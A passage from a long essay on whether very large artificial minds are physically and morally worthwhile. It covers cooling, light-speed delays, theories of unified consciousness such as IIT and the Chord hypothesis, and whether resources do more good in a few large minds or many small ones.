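Engineers could also pump coolant through a mind and attach radiators much larger than its surface. But the pipes take up room, and a larger mind needs a larger share of its volume for them. Sandberg's post derives a formula in which, for large minds, the volume left for computing grows with the square of the radius instead of the cube. Doubling the radius of such a mind gives it eight times the volume but only four times as much computing material.

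If the quantum dots run at full speed, his formula leaves only about 0.5% of a sphere with a one-kilometre radius for computing. At 3% of full speed, the share rises to 86%. The cooling pipes also push the computing parts further apart, so signals take longer to travel between them.

A mind could avoid most of these problems by spreading out into a swarm of separate machines around a star. Astronomers who look for alien civilisations disagree about the best distance. Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, argues for a cold swarm far from the star. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, so a civilisation could erase 30 times as many bits per joule at 10 K as at 300 K. But cold surfaces radiate heat very weakly. To lose one watt, a thin panel that radiates from both sides needs an area of about 11 square centimetres at 300 K and 425 square metres at 12 K, which is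 roughly the size of a basketball court.

The astronomer Jason Wright has argued for compact, hot swarms because building such a large area takes so much material. In his analysis, doubling the computing rate of a complete shell takes 16 times the mass. Garrett replies that very thin panels made from comets and asteroids would keep the amount of material manageable, and that a long-lived civilisation would care more about saving energy than material. He accepts that nobody can say in advance which would be scarcer.

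A mind that wanted to act as a single agent would have another reason to stay close to the star. A panel would have to be about 900 times as far from the Sun to settle at 10 K as to settle at 300 K. A swarm at 10 K could erase 30 times as many bits with the same energy, but messages between its panels would take 900 times as long.

### Cannell's argument for small minds

The signal-delay objection dates back to at least the 1990s. In a 1998 mailing-list discussion, Mark Grant asked how fast anyone could think if light took nearly a second to cross their brain. He doubted that Jupiter-sized brains would be much use except for running trillions of separate minds.

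In *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Jacob Cannell estimates that an electronic mind built like a brain could do a second's worth of human thinking in about 1,000 clock cycles. At a billion cycles per second, it would think a million times as fast as we do and experience a year every 30 seconds. Light would seem to travel at 300 metres per second, about as fast as a jet airliner.

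A mind that thought a billion times as fast as we do would experience a second every nanosecond, the time light takes to travel 30 centimetres. Cannell argues that its core would have to fit inside a desktop computer for it to make decisions using everything it knew, though it could keep more knowledge further away and wait for it. Sending a message around the world would take years of its subjective time. Cannell expects that societies of such minds would split into separate cultures and take little interest in space. He said elsewhere that physics rules out planet-sized computers, or "Jupiter brains", and that a computer ten billion times smaller would probably be better.

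Signal delay already limits trading machines in financial markets. One commenter on Cannell's essay pointed out that machines more than a few kilometres apart often can't usefully exchange information, because prices change before the message arrives.

The argument is convincing for a mind that wants to think as fast as possible and use all of itself for each thought, but nothing in physics forces a mind to do that. Other commenters replied that an AI could wait, and that an uploaded human might not want to run at top speed all the time. One suggested that a mind bored with watching a bullet cross a room could sleep for a few milliseconds. Cannell shows that a mind can't be very fast, very large and tightly unified all at once. This rules out the kind of Jupiter brain that many people probably imagine, but not every kind.

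### Fast parts in a slow whole

A large mind could also let its small parts run quickly and coordinate with the whole only occasionally. Sandberg observes that human brains already do something like this, with low-level systems handling most perception and movement and slower, higher-level systems stepping in when necessary. People often feel that they consciously started actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them, yet they still feel like a single mind. Sandberg conjectures that a similar arrangement with more levels could support much larger minds.

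Shainline gives the example of a network the size of the Earth. Each region the size of a large data centre could combine its information every microsecond, while the whole network did so about four times a second, so each region would go through about 250,000 cycles for every cycle of the whole. He doubts that this would work for a network of asteroids, because messages between them could take several seconds or longer. The asteroids would be more like people talking to one another than parts of one mind.

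Den Otter (1998), replying to Grant in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, proposed a simpler arrangement in which a Jupiter brain could run its "essential self" on a small part of its mass and use the rest as a backup or a kind of unconscious. Cannell's desktop-sized core with a distant library is much the same idea, since both combine a small mind with a large memory.

A hierarchy might even make life more convenient. In his post, Sandberg addresses the worry that very fast minds would lose interest in the outside world because it would seem frozen to them. He replies that a civilisation of such minds could be slow enough as a whole to find the world moving at a comfortable speed, even if each member found it motionless.

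The brain is encouraging but limited evidence that hierarchies work. Its delays are at most about ten times its cycle time, while the delays in a shell the size of Earth's orbit are a trillion times as long as a nanosecond cycle. A company can still have a strategy if its post takes a day to reach the head office, but it would be hard to run if replies took 30,000 years, which is about how long a trillion one-second cycles would last.

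### The Dyson Minds workshop

In June 2025, about 25 researchers from astronomy, engineering, AI and other fields met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss "Dyson Minds", hypothetical artificial intelligences that take their energy from the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies, and how astronomers might detect them. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) report in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* that signal delay may matter more than total power in determining whether such a system is one mind or a loose federation of smaller ones.

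Signal delays would be about ten minutes in a swarm around a star like the Sun, but could be days or years in one around a giant black hole. A large swarm would capture more energy than a compact mind, but it would gradually lose the coordination that a compact mind could maintain.

The participants thought a large Dyson Mind would need several "rates of cognition". Fast controllers would run individual machines, slower coordinators would manage rings of them, and perhaps a very slow system would set goals for everything below it. Each part would do as much as possible locally and share only its conclusions. Curtis and colleagues compare this to AI systems in which specialised submodels work mostly on their own, but warn that this design is a poor choice for anyone who wants a single coherent mind.

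They also distinguish delay from capacity. A radio or laser link delivers a short message as quickly as physics allows, but it might be more efficient to carry a very large collection of data physically. In their example of a swarm one parsec (3.3 light-years) from a black hole, a spacecraft taking about 30,000 years could deliver a zettabyte (10^21 bytes) roughly as soon as a typical radio link could. Better transmitters would increase capacity, but even the shortest message would still take 3.3 years to reach the swarm from the centre.

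According to the report, there may be no maximum size for a brain, provided that its design can adapt to ever longer delays. But the obvious way to adapt is to have distant parts communicate less and decide more for themselves, which also makes the system a federation. The difference between a single mind and a federation may be one of degree. A swarm whose parts shared the same goals and memories might deserve to be called one mind even if they rarely communicated, while a swarm of competing agents would be more like an ecosystem.

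The report summarises a discussion, and nobody has tested any of these designs at close to that scale. But the basic claim about delay depends only on the speed of light and simple arithmetic.

### Total and unified computation

Much of the disagreement between Cannell and Sandberg disappears once we distinguish total computation from unified computation. Total computation is the work done by all the parts, and it keeps growing as long as someone can supply more material, energy and cooling. Unified computation is the work the parts can do while staying synchronized. For a given cycle time t, it stops growing once the system reaches a radius of tc/2, however much material is available.

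In his post, Sandberg accepts both points. He says a larger computer is always better if only capacity matters, but the speed of light sets a limit if the parts have to stay synchronised. He expects asteroid-sized computers to be far easier to build than Jupiter-sized ones, and he thinks any planet-sized system will either compute reversibly or consist mostly of storage.

His 1999 designs Zeus and Uranos show how much the two kinds of computation can differ. Uranos is a swarm at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun. It could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus, but an average message between distant parts would take 11 minutes, compared with a few hundredths of a second in Zeus.

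How much a mind gains from extra processors depends on the task. Sandberg gives the example of adding up a long list of numbers. One processor has to add a million numbers one at a time, but a million processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. Extra processors hardly help with predicting the paths of three stars that pull on one another, because each step depends on the one before.

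The search for new experiences probably includes both kinds of task. A composer with a mind the size of Earth's orbit could try out an enormous number of melodies at once in different parts of it. But if she wanted her whole mind to hear each version and respond before she wrote the next, she could finish fewer than 90 a day.

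## Whether a very large mind would have a single experience

If a composer's mind were the size of Earth's orbit, it might contain a billion separate subjects instead of one. In that case, one might hear the violins and another the drums, but nobody would hear the whole symphony. The psychologist William James imagined giving twelve men one word each from a sentence. However hard each man concentrates on his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

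A system containing a billion subjects could still be valuable, since each might have a good life. But its size would not give any of them a larger experience than a small mind could have. The hope that bigger minds will have new kinds of experiences therefore depends on experiences growing with the size of the system.

A very large mind might act as a single agent without having a single experience. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) asks how to count the minds, if there are any, in AI language models that hold many conversations at once in distant data centres. One criterion is whether you can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a single coherent, fairly simple set of beliefs and desires. Another is whether it is a conscious subject. A planet-sized computer that carried out one plan would meet the first criterion, but it might have no experience as a whole.

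### Chord and Arpeggio

The binding problem also involves time. In *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2026) asks whether the physical facts behind a ball's colour and its shape must hold at the same instant for someone to experience the two together. He calls these facts the ingredients of the experience. An ingredient might be a firing pattern in one group of neurons.

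Under the Chord hypothesis, all the ingredients must be present together for at least one instant, like the notes of a chord. Under the Arpeggio hypothesis, each ingredient must occur within a short window of time, but they need never overlap.

Bennett proves that holding together is a stricter condition than occurring in the same window. Suppose a machine's colour unit is active only on odd steps and its shape unit only on even steps. Both are active at some point in any two steps, but never at the same time. More generally, if a machine can have at most ten units active at once, it can never satisfy Chord for an experience that needs eleven, though it could satisfy Arpeggio's condition by cycling through them. (The hypotheses themselves are rivals, as *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out. Arpeggio also holds that some experiences really are spread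 out in this way, which Chord denies.)

These theorems don't show which hypothesis is true of experience, so Bennett turns to neuroscience. In experiments where one stimulus masks another, distant brain regions briefly synchronise when people consciously perceive the masked stimulus, although local activity can be similar when they don't. During non-REM sleep, a magnetic pulse to the cortex causes a strong response that doesn't spread. A measure of the spread and variety of the brain's responses to such pulses also tracks consciousness across waking, sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury.

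These findings are good evidence that consciousness depends on distant parts of the brain working together, but much weaker evidence that all the ingredients must hold at one instant. Musicians who share out the notes of an arpeggio also have to coordinate, even though they play at different times. Bennett accepts that the findings don't prove Chord and treats it as a working hypothesis.

He also objects that Arpeggio is too permissive, because almost anything, even a river or a galaxy, could satisfy it over a long enough period. But requiring the ingredients to influence one another, even if they aren't simultaneous, could exclude many such cases.

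Chord also has a problem with very large minds because, according to relativity, observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. For events on opposite sides of Jupiter, two observers with a relative speed of 30 kilometres per second could disagree by about 47 microseconds, or 47,000 cycles of a computer with a one-nanosecond cycle. A supporter of Chord would have to say whose judgement counts, perhaps that of an observer at rest relative to the mind.

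### A size limit for one moment

In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (2026), Bennett adds a second requirement to Chord. The sites that host the ingredients must also exchange signals within the window. This gives a maximum size for a single moment of experience:

D ≤ κvθ

D is the greatest distance between any two sites, v is the highest speed at which signals can travel between them, and θ is the length of the window. The factor κ depends on which sites must exchange signals directly. It is 1 if every site exchanges signals with a central hub, and 1/2 if every site exchanges signals with every other site.

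The formula follows from the requirement that a signal go out and come back within θ. A direct link can therefore be at most vθ/2 long. Two sites on opposite sides of a hub are two links apart, so the distance between them can be at most vθ. In general, κ is half the number of links between the two sites that are furthest apart in the network.

The table gives the maximum size for a window of 0.1 seconds.

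| Signal | Speed | With a hub | With every pair linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants walking | 1 cm per second | 1 mm | 0.5 mm |
| Nerve impulses | 10 m per second | 1 m | 50 cm |
| Light | 300,000 km per second | 30,000 km | 15,000 km |

A human brain, about 15 centimetres across, fits easily within the size limit for a single experience, but an ant colony doesn't. A computer the size of the Earth would fit if its signals travelled at the speed of light, but one the size of Jupiter would be too large under either arrangement.

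Bennett checked the formula in a simple model whose messages suffered random delays. The chance of completing every exchange in time fell sharply near the predicted size. This result supports the arithmetic, but not the assumption, built into the model, that a unified moment needs these exchanges.

He also used published measurements from 15 primates. Their brain masses differed by a factor of 148, but the estimated time for a typical nerve fibre to carry a signal between the two halves of the brain differed by a factor of only 3.4. On his fitted curve, the signal takes about 1.7 times as long in a brain with ten times the mass. The data give a minimum length for any time window that includes both halves, but they don't show that a conscious moment has to include both.

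The limit is also looser than it looks, because κ has no maximum. A line of 10,001 sites, each exchanging signals at the speed of light with neighbours 15,000 kilometres away, would satisfy the formula with a window of 0.1 seconds. The line would be 150 million kilometres long, about the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Light would take more than eight minutes, or 5,000 windows, to travel along it, so nothing at one end could affect the other end within a single window. Anyone who finds that too loose for a unified experience has to limit the number of links, and there is no basis in the formula for choosing one limit over another.

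### The geometric ceiling

*Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness*, by the philosopher Jonathon Sendall, closes this loophole by requiring that a signal be able to travel between any two essential parts and back within the window. For windows of 100 to 500 milliseconds, the paper gives a maximum size of roughly 10^7 to 10^8 metres. The exact limits for a return trip at the speed of light are 15,000 and 75,000 kilometres, so Jupiter is still too large.

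Sendall argues that any theory that ties the unity of a mind to two-way exchange within a fixed time implies a ceiling of this kind, but doesn't argue that experience requires such exchange.

One of the paper's examples is a system falling into a black hole. Once part of it crosses the point of no return, that part can't send signals to the rest. If the system's unity depended on those signals, the system would stop being one subject even though every component still worked. A swarm of machines that slowly drifted apart would similarly lose its unity when replies began to arrive too late.

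### Whether a slower mind escapes

Both limits grow with the window, so a mind could be larger if each of its moments lasted longer. With a central hub, a mind the size of Earth's orbit would need moments of about 17 minutes, the time light takes to cross the orbit. In 80 years it would have about 2.5 million moments, as many as a person whose moments last 0.1 seconds has in 70 hours. However, each of its moments might contain far more than a person's.

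Bennett replies that a mind can't simply choose a longer window. If a moment depends on its ingredients lasting long enough to overlap, the window can be no longer than the life of the shortest-lived ingredient. He estimates that patterns of activity in the human cortex last about 50 milliseconds. Nerve impulses travelling at 10 metres per second cover half a metre in that time, so a moment could be at most that wide.

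This restricts brains much more than computers, which can hold a pattern in memory for 17 minutes or for years. Bennett accepts that slower ingredients allow larger moments. An ant colony's scent trails and division of labour can persist for hours, which would let a colony ten metres across meet the size limit, though he doubts it would meet Chord's other conditions.

A slow mind can therefore escape both limits, unless experience has to happen at roughly human speed, and neither Bennett nor Sendall gives a reason to think so. It is harder to say what the mind's parts would do during each 17-minute moment. If they sat idle, the mind would waste nearly all of its computing power. If they kept thinking, most of their thoughts would begin and end within a single moment, and only slowly changing summaries could belong to the shared experience. The quick thoughts might belong to smaller subjects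 inside the large one, or there might be no large subject.

### Integrated information theory

Theories of consciousness disagree about which of these would happen. The most detailed answer comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. It measures a system's integration by how much more you can infer about its past and future from its present state as a whole than from its parts separately. According to IIT, a set of components is a subject only if it is more integrated than every other set that overlaps it, so no component can belong to two subjects.

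Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply this rule to two people having a conversation. The pair is slightly integrated, but each brain is much more so, and the rule therefore excludes a third subject made up of both. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. Tononi and Koch predict that if doctors gradually weakened those connections, one experience would suddenly split into two. By the same reasoning, if engineers joined two brains more and more closely, a single subject would at some point replace the original two.

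According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the same rule applies to time, and the relevant timescale is the one at which the system is most integrated. A planet-sized mind could therefore have very long moments of experience. But if its regions were more integrated at their own fast timescales than the whole was at its slow one, only the regions would have experiences.

IIT sets no maximum size. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) allows that some subjects may be "exceedingly large". Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, proves that the theory permits single subjects with arbitrarily many components. The example is a ring of units in which each unit switches on at the next step if an odd number of units are on among itself and the next two clockwise. If the ring has at least eight units, and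 the number isn't a multiple of three, the whole ring is always more integrated than any part of it. Φ, the theory's measure of the quantity of experience, also grows without limit as the ring gets larger. When every unit is on, Φ is at least 27 million for 20 units and at least 1.8 × 10^46 for 40.

In a ring of 1,000 units, a change in one unit would take about 500 steps to reach all the others. Sendall lists IIT among the theories that imply a ceiling, but under IIT this simple model counts as a single subject even though its parts can't all respond to one another quickly.

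A huge Φ may not mean a rich experience. In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) consider a grid of inactive logic gates, whose Φ also grows without limit as the grid gets larger. On their reading of the theory, the grid would have only a minimal experience of empty space, which would never develop. Mayeux's ring seems to have the same weakness, because its enormous Φ values apply to the state in which every unit is on, and the ring's rule then keeps every unit on for ever.

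According to IIT, whether a computer has a single experience depends on its physical circuits, not its software. Tononi and Koch suspect that an ordinary computer would break up into many tiny subjects with almost no experience, since each transistor connects to only a few others. If so, a planet covered in such computers would just contain more of these tiny subjects, even if it ran a perfect simulation of a planet-sized brain. (Pearce also denies that ordinary computers can have unified experiences, but for reasons to do with quantum physics.) Mayeux's ring weakens Tononi and Koch's argument a little, since its units have only three inputs each and still form one subject, so the pattern of the wiring must matter as well as the number of connections.

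Nobody can yet use the theory to settle such cases. Barrett and colleagues point out that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems, including brains, and that nobody has computed it for any of them. The rule against overlapping subjects matters a great deal in very large systems, and they consider it reasonable but not obvious from introspection.

### Global workspace theory and functionalism

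According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that many specialised processes can use it. For example, the sight of a snake becomes conscious when it is available to speech, memory and planning at once. On this theory, a planet-sized system could be one subject if a single workspace served the whole planet, but it might be several if each continent had its own.

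The theory gives less reason to expect that one large subject would have a larger *experience*. The human workspace can hold only a few things at once, although billions of neurons work outside it. A planet-sized mind could have far more specialised processes than a brain and still broadcast only a few of their results at a time. Its designers would also have to enlarge the workspace to give it a larger experience.

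It is also unclear how long a broadcast may take. At the speed of light, a broadcast would cross a planet quickly even by human standards, but it would take a very long time to cross Earth's orbit. If the theory describes only what a workspace does, a slow workspace may qualify just as well. If it requires all the processes to respond within a fixed time, Sendall's ceiling applies.

Functionalists have the least reason to think that size would prevent a mind from having a single experience. On their view, a planet-sized computer with the right organisation would be a single subject even if each thought took a year. But not all functionalists have to accept this. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), you can believe that consciousness is computational and still deny that conventional digital hardware could have it. Bennett thinks consciousness may be purely functional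 but still depend on when each part of the computation happens.

The same planet-sized computer could therefore contain one subject, trillions or none, depending on which theory of consciousness is right, and it might behave identically in every case. The speed of light limits how quickly its parts can respond to one another. Whether slow responses would divide its experience depends on the theory, and no experiment has yet settled which one is correct.

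### Whether the United States is conscious

If large, scattered systems can be conscious, the United States may already be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists, who think consciousness comes from the way matter is organised, should take seriously the possibility that the country itself has experiences, in addition to those of its citizens.

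Schwitzgebel begins with two imaginary species. "Supersquids" have brains spread across a thousand limbs, which can detach and swim away while staying in touch by light signals. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and they think at about a tenth of our speed. Both species make friends and discuss Shakespeare or philosophy. He thinks it would be mere prejudice to deny that they are conscious because of what is inside them. If he is right, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and the parts can be animals.

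Most materialists think that rabbits are conscious, so they don't think a conscious being needs to be very clever. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States meets the usual materialist criteria for consciousness at least as well as a rabbit does. It responds to threats, pursues goals, counts its own population and negotiates with other countries.

Its people also exchange a great deal of information. It had about 300 million people when he wrote, each with roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye. If one in 300 of those cells carried information from other people, there would be about 10^14 connections, roughly as many as in a human brain.

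The obvious reply is that no conscious being can have other conscious beings as parts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated such a rule for pain, and Tononi's rule against overlapping subjects has a similar effect. Schwitzgebel thinks such rules have worse consequences than the one they avoid. Suppose tiny conscious creatures entered your brain and each took over the job of one neuron. You would act and speak exactly as before, but Putnam's rule implies that you could no longer feel pain. On Tononi's theory, one extra postal vote could make a large and complicated election more integrated than any voter's brain. Every voter would then become unconscious, without any of them acting differently.

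Schwitzgebel also considers the objection that consciousness needs fast, synchronised signals. He imagines planet-sized aliens whose thoughts involve hours-long delays but who otherwise behave much like us, and sees no good reason to call them unconscious. Anyone who agrees should reject any fixed limit based on human timing. But Bennett could reply that his limit allows such aliens if their moments are long enough.

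Chalmers suggested a more promising objection, though he didn't endorse it. Most of the country's intelligence may come from the abilities of individual Americans, not from the way they interact. For example, a robot steered by two people talking to each other inside it might behave intelligently, but few would think it had a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that 300 million people exchange far more information than two do, and that specialised parts of the human brain also do much of their work separately before sharing the results.

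This reply is only partly convincing. Counting light-sensitive cells shows how much information could pass between people, but not how much of it helps the country think. Most of what Americans see has no effect on anything the country does as a whole. The antheads example is a good reason to think a group *could* be conscious, but the insects in it work together far more closely than Americans do.

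*How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (Kammerer, 2015) proposes a principle that would let materialists avoid the conclusion that the United States is probably conscious. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel replies that the principle seems ad hoc, might not exclude every real group, and would make a group's consciousness depend oddly on structural details inside its members. He isn't sure of his own conclusion, and thinks his argument may instead be a reason to look for better theories, or to distrust any theory that claims to cover every possible mind.

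Even if the United States is conscious, its experience may be simpler than any one citizen's, despite the hundreds of millions of human brains among its parts. Schwitzgebel compares its intelligence to a small mammal's and leaves open what, if anything, it feels like for a country to enforce an embargo.

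## Whether resources do more good in a few large minds or many small ones

Suppose engineers could control how many minds a planet-sized computer contained. They could run it as one vast mind, trillions of minds like ours, or far more minds with the capacities of an insect. If they wanted to create as much well-being as possible, the right choice would depend on how the value of a mind's life changes with the mind's size.

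### The best size for a mind

Let C be the total computing resources, s the resources each mind uses, and v(s) the value of the life of a mind that size. There are enough resources for C/s minds, so the total value is:

(C/s) × v(s)

Since C only multiplies the result, the best size is the one with the highest v(s)/s, the value per unit of resources.

Suppose the life of a mind of size s has value v(s) = s^a, for a fixed number a. Splitting one mind into k equal minds then multiplies the total value by k^(1−a). With a = 0.5, a mind 100 times as large has a life 10 times as good, so splitting it into 100 raises the total tenfold. With a = 1.2, the larger mind's life is about 251 times as good, so splitting it into 100 cuts the total to about 40%.

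| a | Total after splitting one mind into 100 | Total after splitting one mind into a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.1 | 63% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 6% |

If a is even slightly below 1, minds should be as small as possible, and if it is slightly above 1, one mind should have all the resources.

Giving one mind more resources can keep improving its life forever and still do less good than dividing them among many minds. For example, if the value of a life is the base-ten logarithm of the resources it gets, a single mind with a million units has a life worth 6. The total value is highest when each mind gets about 2.7 units. Each life is then worth only 0.43, but a million units would support about 368,000 such minds, worth about 160,000 in total.

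If a mind's value rises slowly with size, then steeply, then levels off, the best size can be in the middle. One example of such an S-shaped curve is v(s) = 100s²/(s² + 100).

| Size of each mind | Value of one life | Value per unit of resources | Total from 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 990 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 80 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 990 |

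The peak of v(s)/s is where its slope is zero, which gives v′(s) = v(s)/s. At that size, one more unit of resources adds as much value as the mind's average unit. A smaller mind gains more than its average from another unit, so it is worth enlarging. A larger mind gains less, so the unit would do more good in a new mind. In this example, the best size is 10.

What is best for one mind can therefore conflict with what is best overall. Growing a mind from size 10 to size 20 would raise the value of its life from 50 to 80. But the extra ten units could instead support a second mind of size 10, for a total value of 100.

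### Which way the curve bends

Shulman and Bostrom reason similarly. They say that if welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, insects may already have a far greater total capacity for welfare than humans, and the best future would contain enormous numbers of the simplest minds that can have any welfare. If welfare grows faster than resource use, a few giant minds would be best.

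They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, because the curve would need a threshold or a kink near our size. This seems right, since our brain size didn't evolve to produce as much well-being as possible. Even if our size were ideal, our design probably wouldn't be. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people.

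Nobody knows whether larger minds get more or less value from each unit of resources. In 2009 the philosopher Toby Ord replied to Hanson's argument on Overcoming Bias that no experience could be astronomically valuable to creatures like us. Ord accepted that the value of any region of space probably has some upper limit, but said we don't know what that limit is or how fast it rises with the region's size.

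William Kiely, a reader of Karnofsky's essay, was building on this comment when he suggested that consciousness might have economies of scale. An ideal mind with a million times the computation of a human brain might have far more than a million times the welfare. With a = 1.2, it would have about 16 million times as much. Kiely didn't know whether to give this a probability of 10% or 90%. Ord's point allows for economies of scale, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

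The shape of the curve also depends on what makes a life go well. If satisfying preferences is enough, very small minds do well, because engineers could build one whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, which is already true. If achievement matters, and the best achievements come from elaborate plans with many levels, larger minds have an advantage. For hedonists, the answer depends on how pleasure scales with the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a larger mind could contain a greater amount of pleasure, even though a pleasure that takes up a mind's whole attention may seem as intense as possible.

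A mind can also use extra hardware to think faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect speed to rise almost in proportion to hardware at first, so a mind with twice the hardware could have almost two years of experience in one calendar year. Further increases in speed would take more hardware as the mind approached the limits of technology. Until then, one mind running 1,000 times as fast would have about as many years of experience as 1,000 minds at normal speed. Which is better depends on whether an extra year is worth as much in a mind that has already had hundreds of them as in a new mind.

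### Super-beneficiaries and the utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it to maximise total well-being, which Nozick thought counted against utilitarianism. Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life, but easy to imagine millions of people, who could produce the same result together.

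Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could make this a practical problem. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being a "super-beneficiary". A "super-patient", a more controversial idea, is a being whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status. A super-beneficiary needn't be large. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, each mind would need 1/120 as much energy as a person, so it would be a super-beneficiary even if its life were no better than ours.

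*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for not distinguishing between one mind that outweighs humans and many minds that do so collectively. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first way they list for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries is by reproducing very quickly. The criticism is fair, because having many copies doesn't help a mind get more from its resources. Utilitarians would face much the same demand for resources either way, but anyone who cares how resources are divided among individuals would see a big difference between one super-beneficiary and a billion minds with modest claims.

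If the goal is to maximize total well-being, diminishing returns reduce the monster's share of resources. Suppose a human's well-being is the square root of their resources, and a monster's is 1,000 times the square root of its own. The total is highest when an extra unit of resources would add the same well-being to either, which happens when the monster has a million times as much as the human. The human therefore gets about a millionth of the resources, but would get nothing if returns didn't diminish for either of them.

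Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Utilitarians would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be very rich. If digital minds made the world a million times wealthier, 0.01% of the total would be 100 times everything we have now. Such a deal would be hard to maintain once humans are a tiny and much slower minority.

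### Counting neurons

Animals have minds of very different sizes, so they might show how welfare changes with size. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so one human has as many neurons as about 390 chickens. If an animal's moral weight were proportional to its number of neurons raised to the power a, the 390 chickens together would count as much as the human when a = 1, about 20 times as much when a = 0.5, and only about 30% as much when a = 1.2.

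Some people use neuron counts this way, but Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has studied how to compare the welfare of different species, thinks they are a poor measure on their own. Adam Shriver, who wrote its summary, considers three arguments for using them.

Shriver questions both steps of the argument that animals with more neurons are more intelligent and therefore matter more. How much information a brain can process also depends on how its neurons connect, how far apart they are and how quickly they can fire again. Few people think a child's pain matters less because the child would do worse on an intelligence test. Intelligence might even make some pain easier to bear, since a person can understand that it will soon be over.

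Another argument is that extra neurons produce more consciousness, or stronger pleasures and pains. One study found that people who were more sensitive to pain had a thicker cortex in one region, but other studies linked greater pain to smaller volumes in brain areas associated with pain. Brain scans can't yet measure pain reliably across different conditions, and the pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

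The last argument is that animals need a certain number of neurons for abilities that matter to welfare. This is true, but the number may be low. Bees can use one sense to recognise an object they learned through another, and they seem to play. Shriver thinks researchers should test for such abilities directly and treat neuron counts as one piece of evidence among several.

A commenter on *Small animals have enormous brains for their size* calculated that if moral weight were the square root of an animal's neuron count, the 1.5 to 2.5 million mites thought to live on your body would together matter at least 80 times as much as you. Most people would conclude that the square-root curve is wrong, or that mites fall below some threshold for having any welfare.

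Even if we could measure animal welfare reliably, we might not learn much about how welfare changes with size in artificial minds. A bee's mind differs from a human's in design as well as size, and engineers could change one without the other.

### Whether copies add experience

Multiplying v(s) by the number of minds assumes that every mind counts, even if it is an exact copy of another. Anyone who thinks identical minds share a single experience would reject this assumption.

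Bostrom argues in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one, even though the experiences feel the same. Otherwise, if the universe is so large that every possible human experience already happens somewhere, torturing someone would add no pain to the universe, because exactly the same pain would already exist elsewhere. This is a strong argument for anyone who thinks torture is bad because of how it feels, though someone who accepted that torture added no pain could still object that it violates the victim's rights.

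Bostrom argues that a computer with unreliable or partly duplicated components could produce a fractional quantity of the same experience. Engineers often make a computer more reliable by having it do every calculation three times and accept the majority answer. A mind running on such a machine might have one experience or three, or something in between if the three sets of circuits shared some parts, and it couldn't tell which. Larger hardware might therefore produce more experience without making the mind smarter or its life more varied.

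Anyone who thinks duplicate minds add no value has a reason to prefer larger minds. A mind with 20 bits of memory has only about a million possible states, so a billion such minds must include many duplicates. Larger minds can differ in far more ways. Even people who value every experience, duplicates included, may hesitate to count every copy as a new *person*. Shulman and Bostrom leave that question open.

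### How much experiences differ in intensity

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, provide some evidence about how much the intensity of pleasure and pain can vary in a human brain. They surveyed 97 adults aged 21 to 64 about the most pleasurable and most painful experiences they could remember. As mentioned earlier, more than half put the ratio between their top two at two to one or higher. Over 85% described a bigger difference between their top two than their scores on a 0-to-10 scale would imply.

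Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and that people have such extreme experiences often enough to matter for policy. On this view, the top few points of the usual scales cover a huge range of feeling. In simulations, heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are fairly common, fitted the survey answers better than narrow ones did.

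A wide range alone wouldn't explain the answers. If you picked ten numbers at random between 0 and a million, the largest would on average be only about 1.13 times the second largest. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 give almost the same ratio, since 10 is about 1.11 times 9. The gap between the top two is large only if a few experiences stand far above the rest.

A power law can produce such gaps. If the chance of an experience being more intense than x were proportional to 1/x, half of all people would find their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, and one in ten would find it at least ten times as intense. The survey answers would fit a tail at least that heavy. But a distribution with a tail that heavy has no finite average unless it stops somewhere. The intensity a human brain can produce must have some upper limit, but the survey can't show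 where it is.

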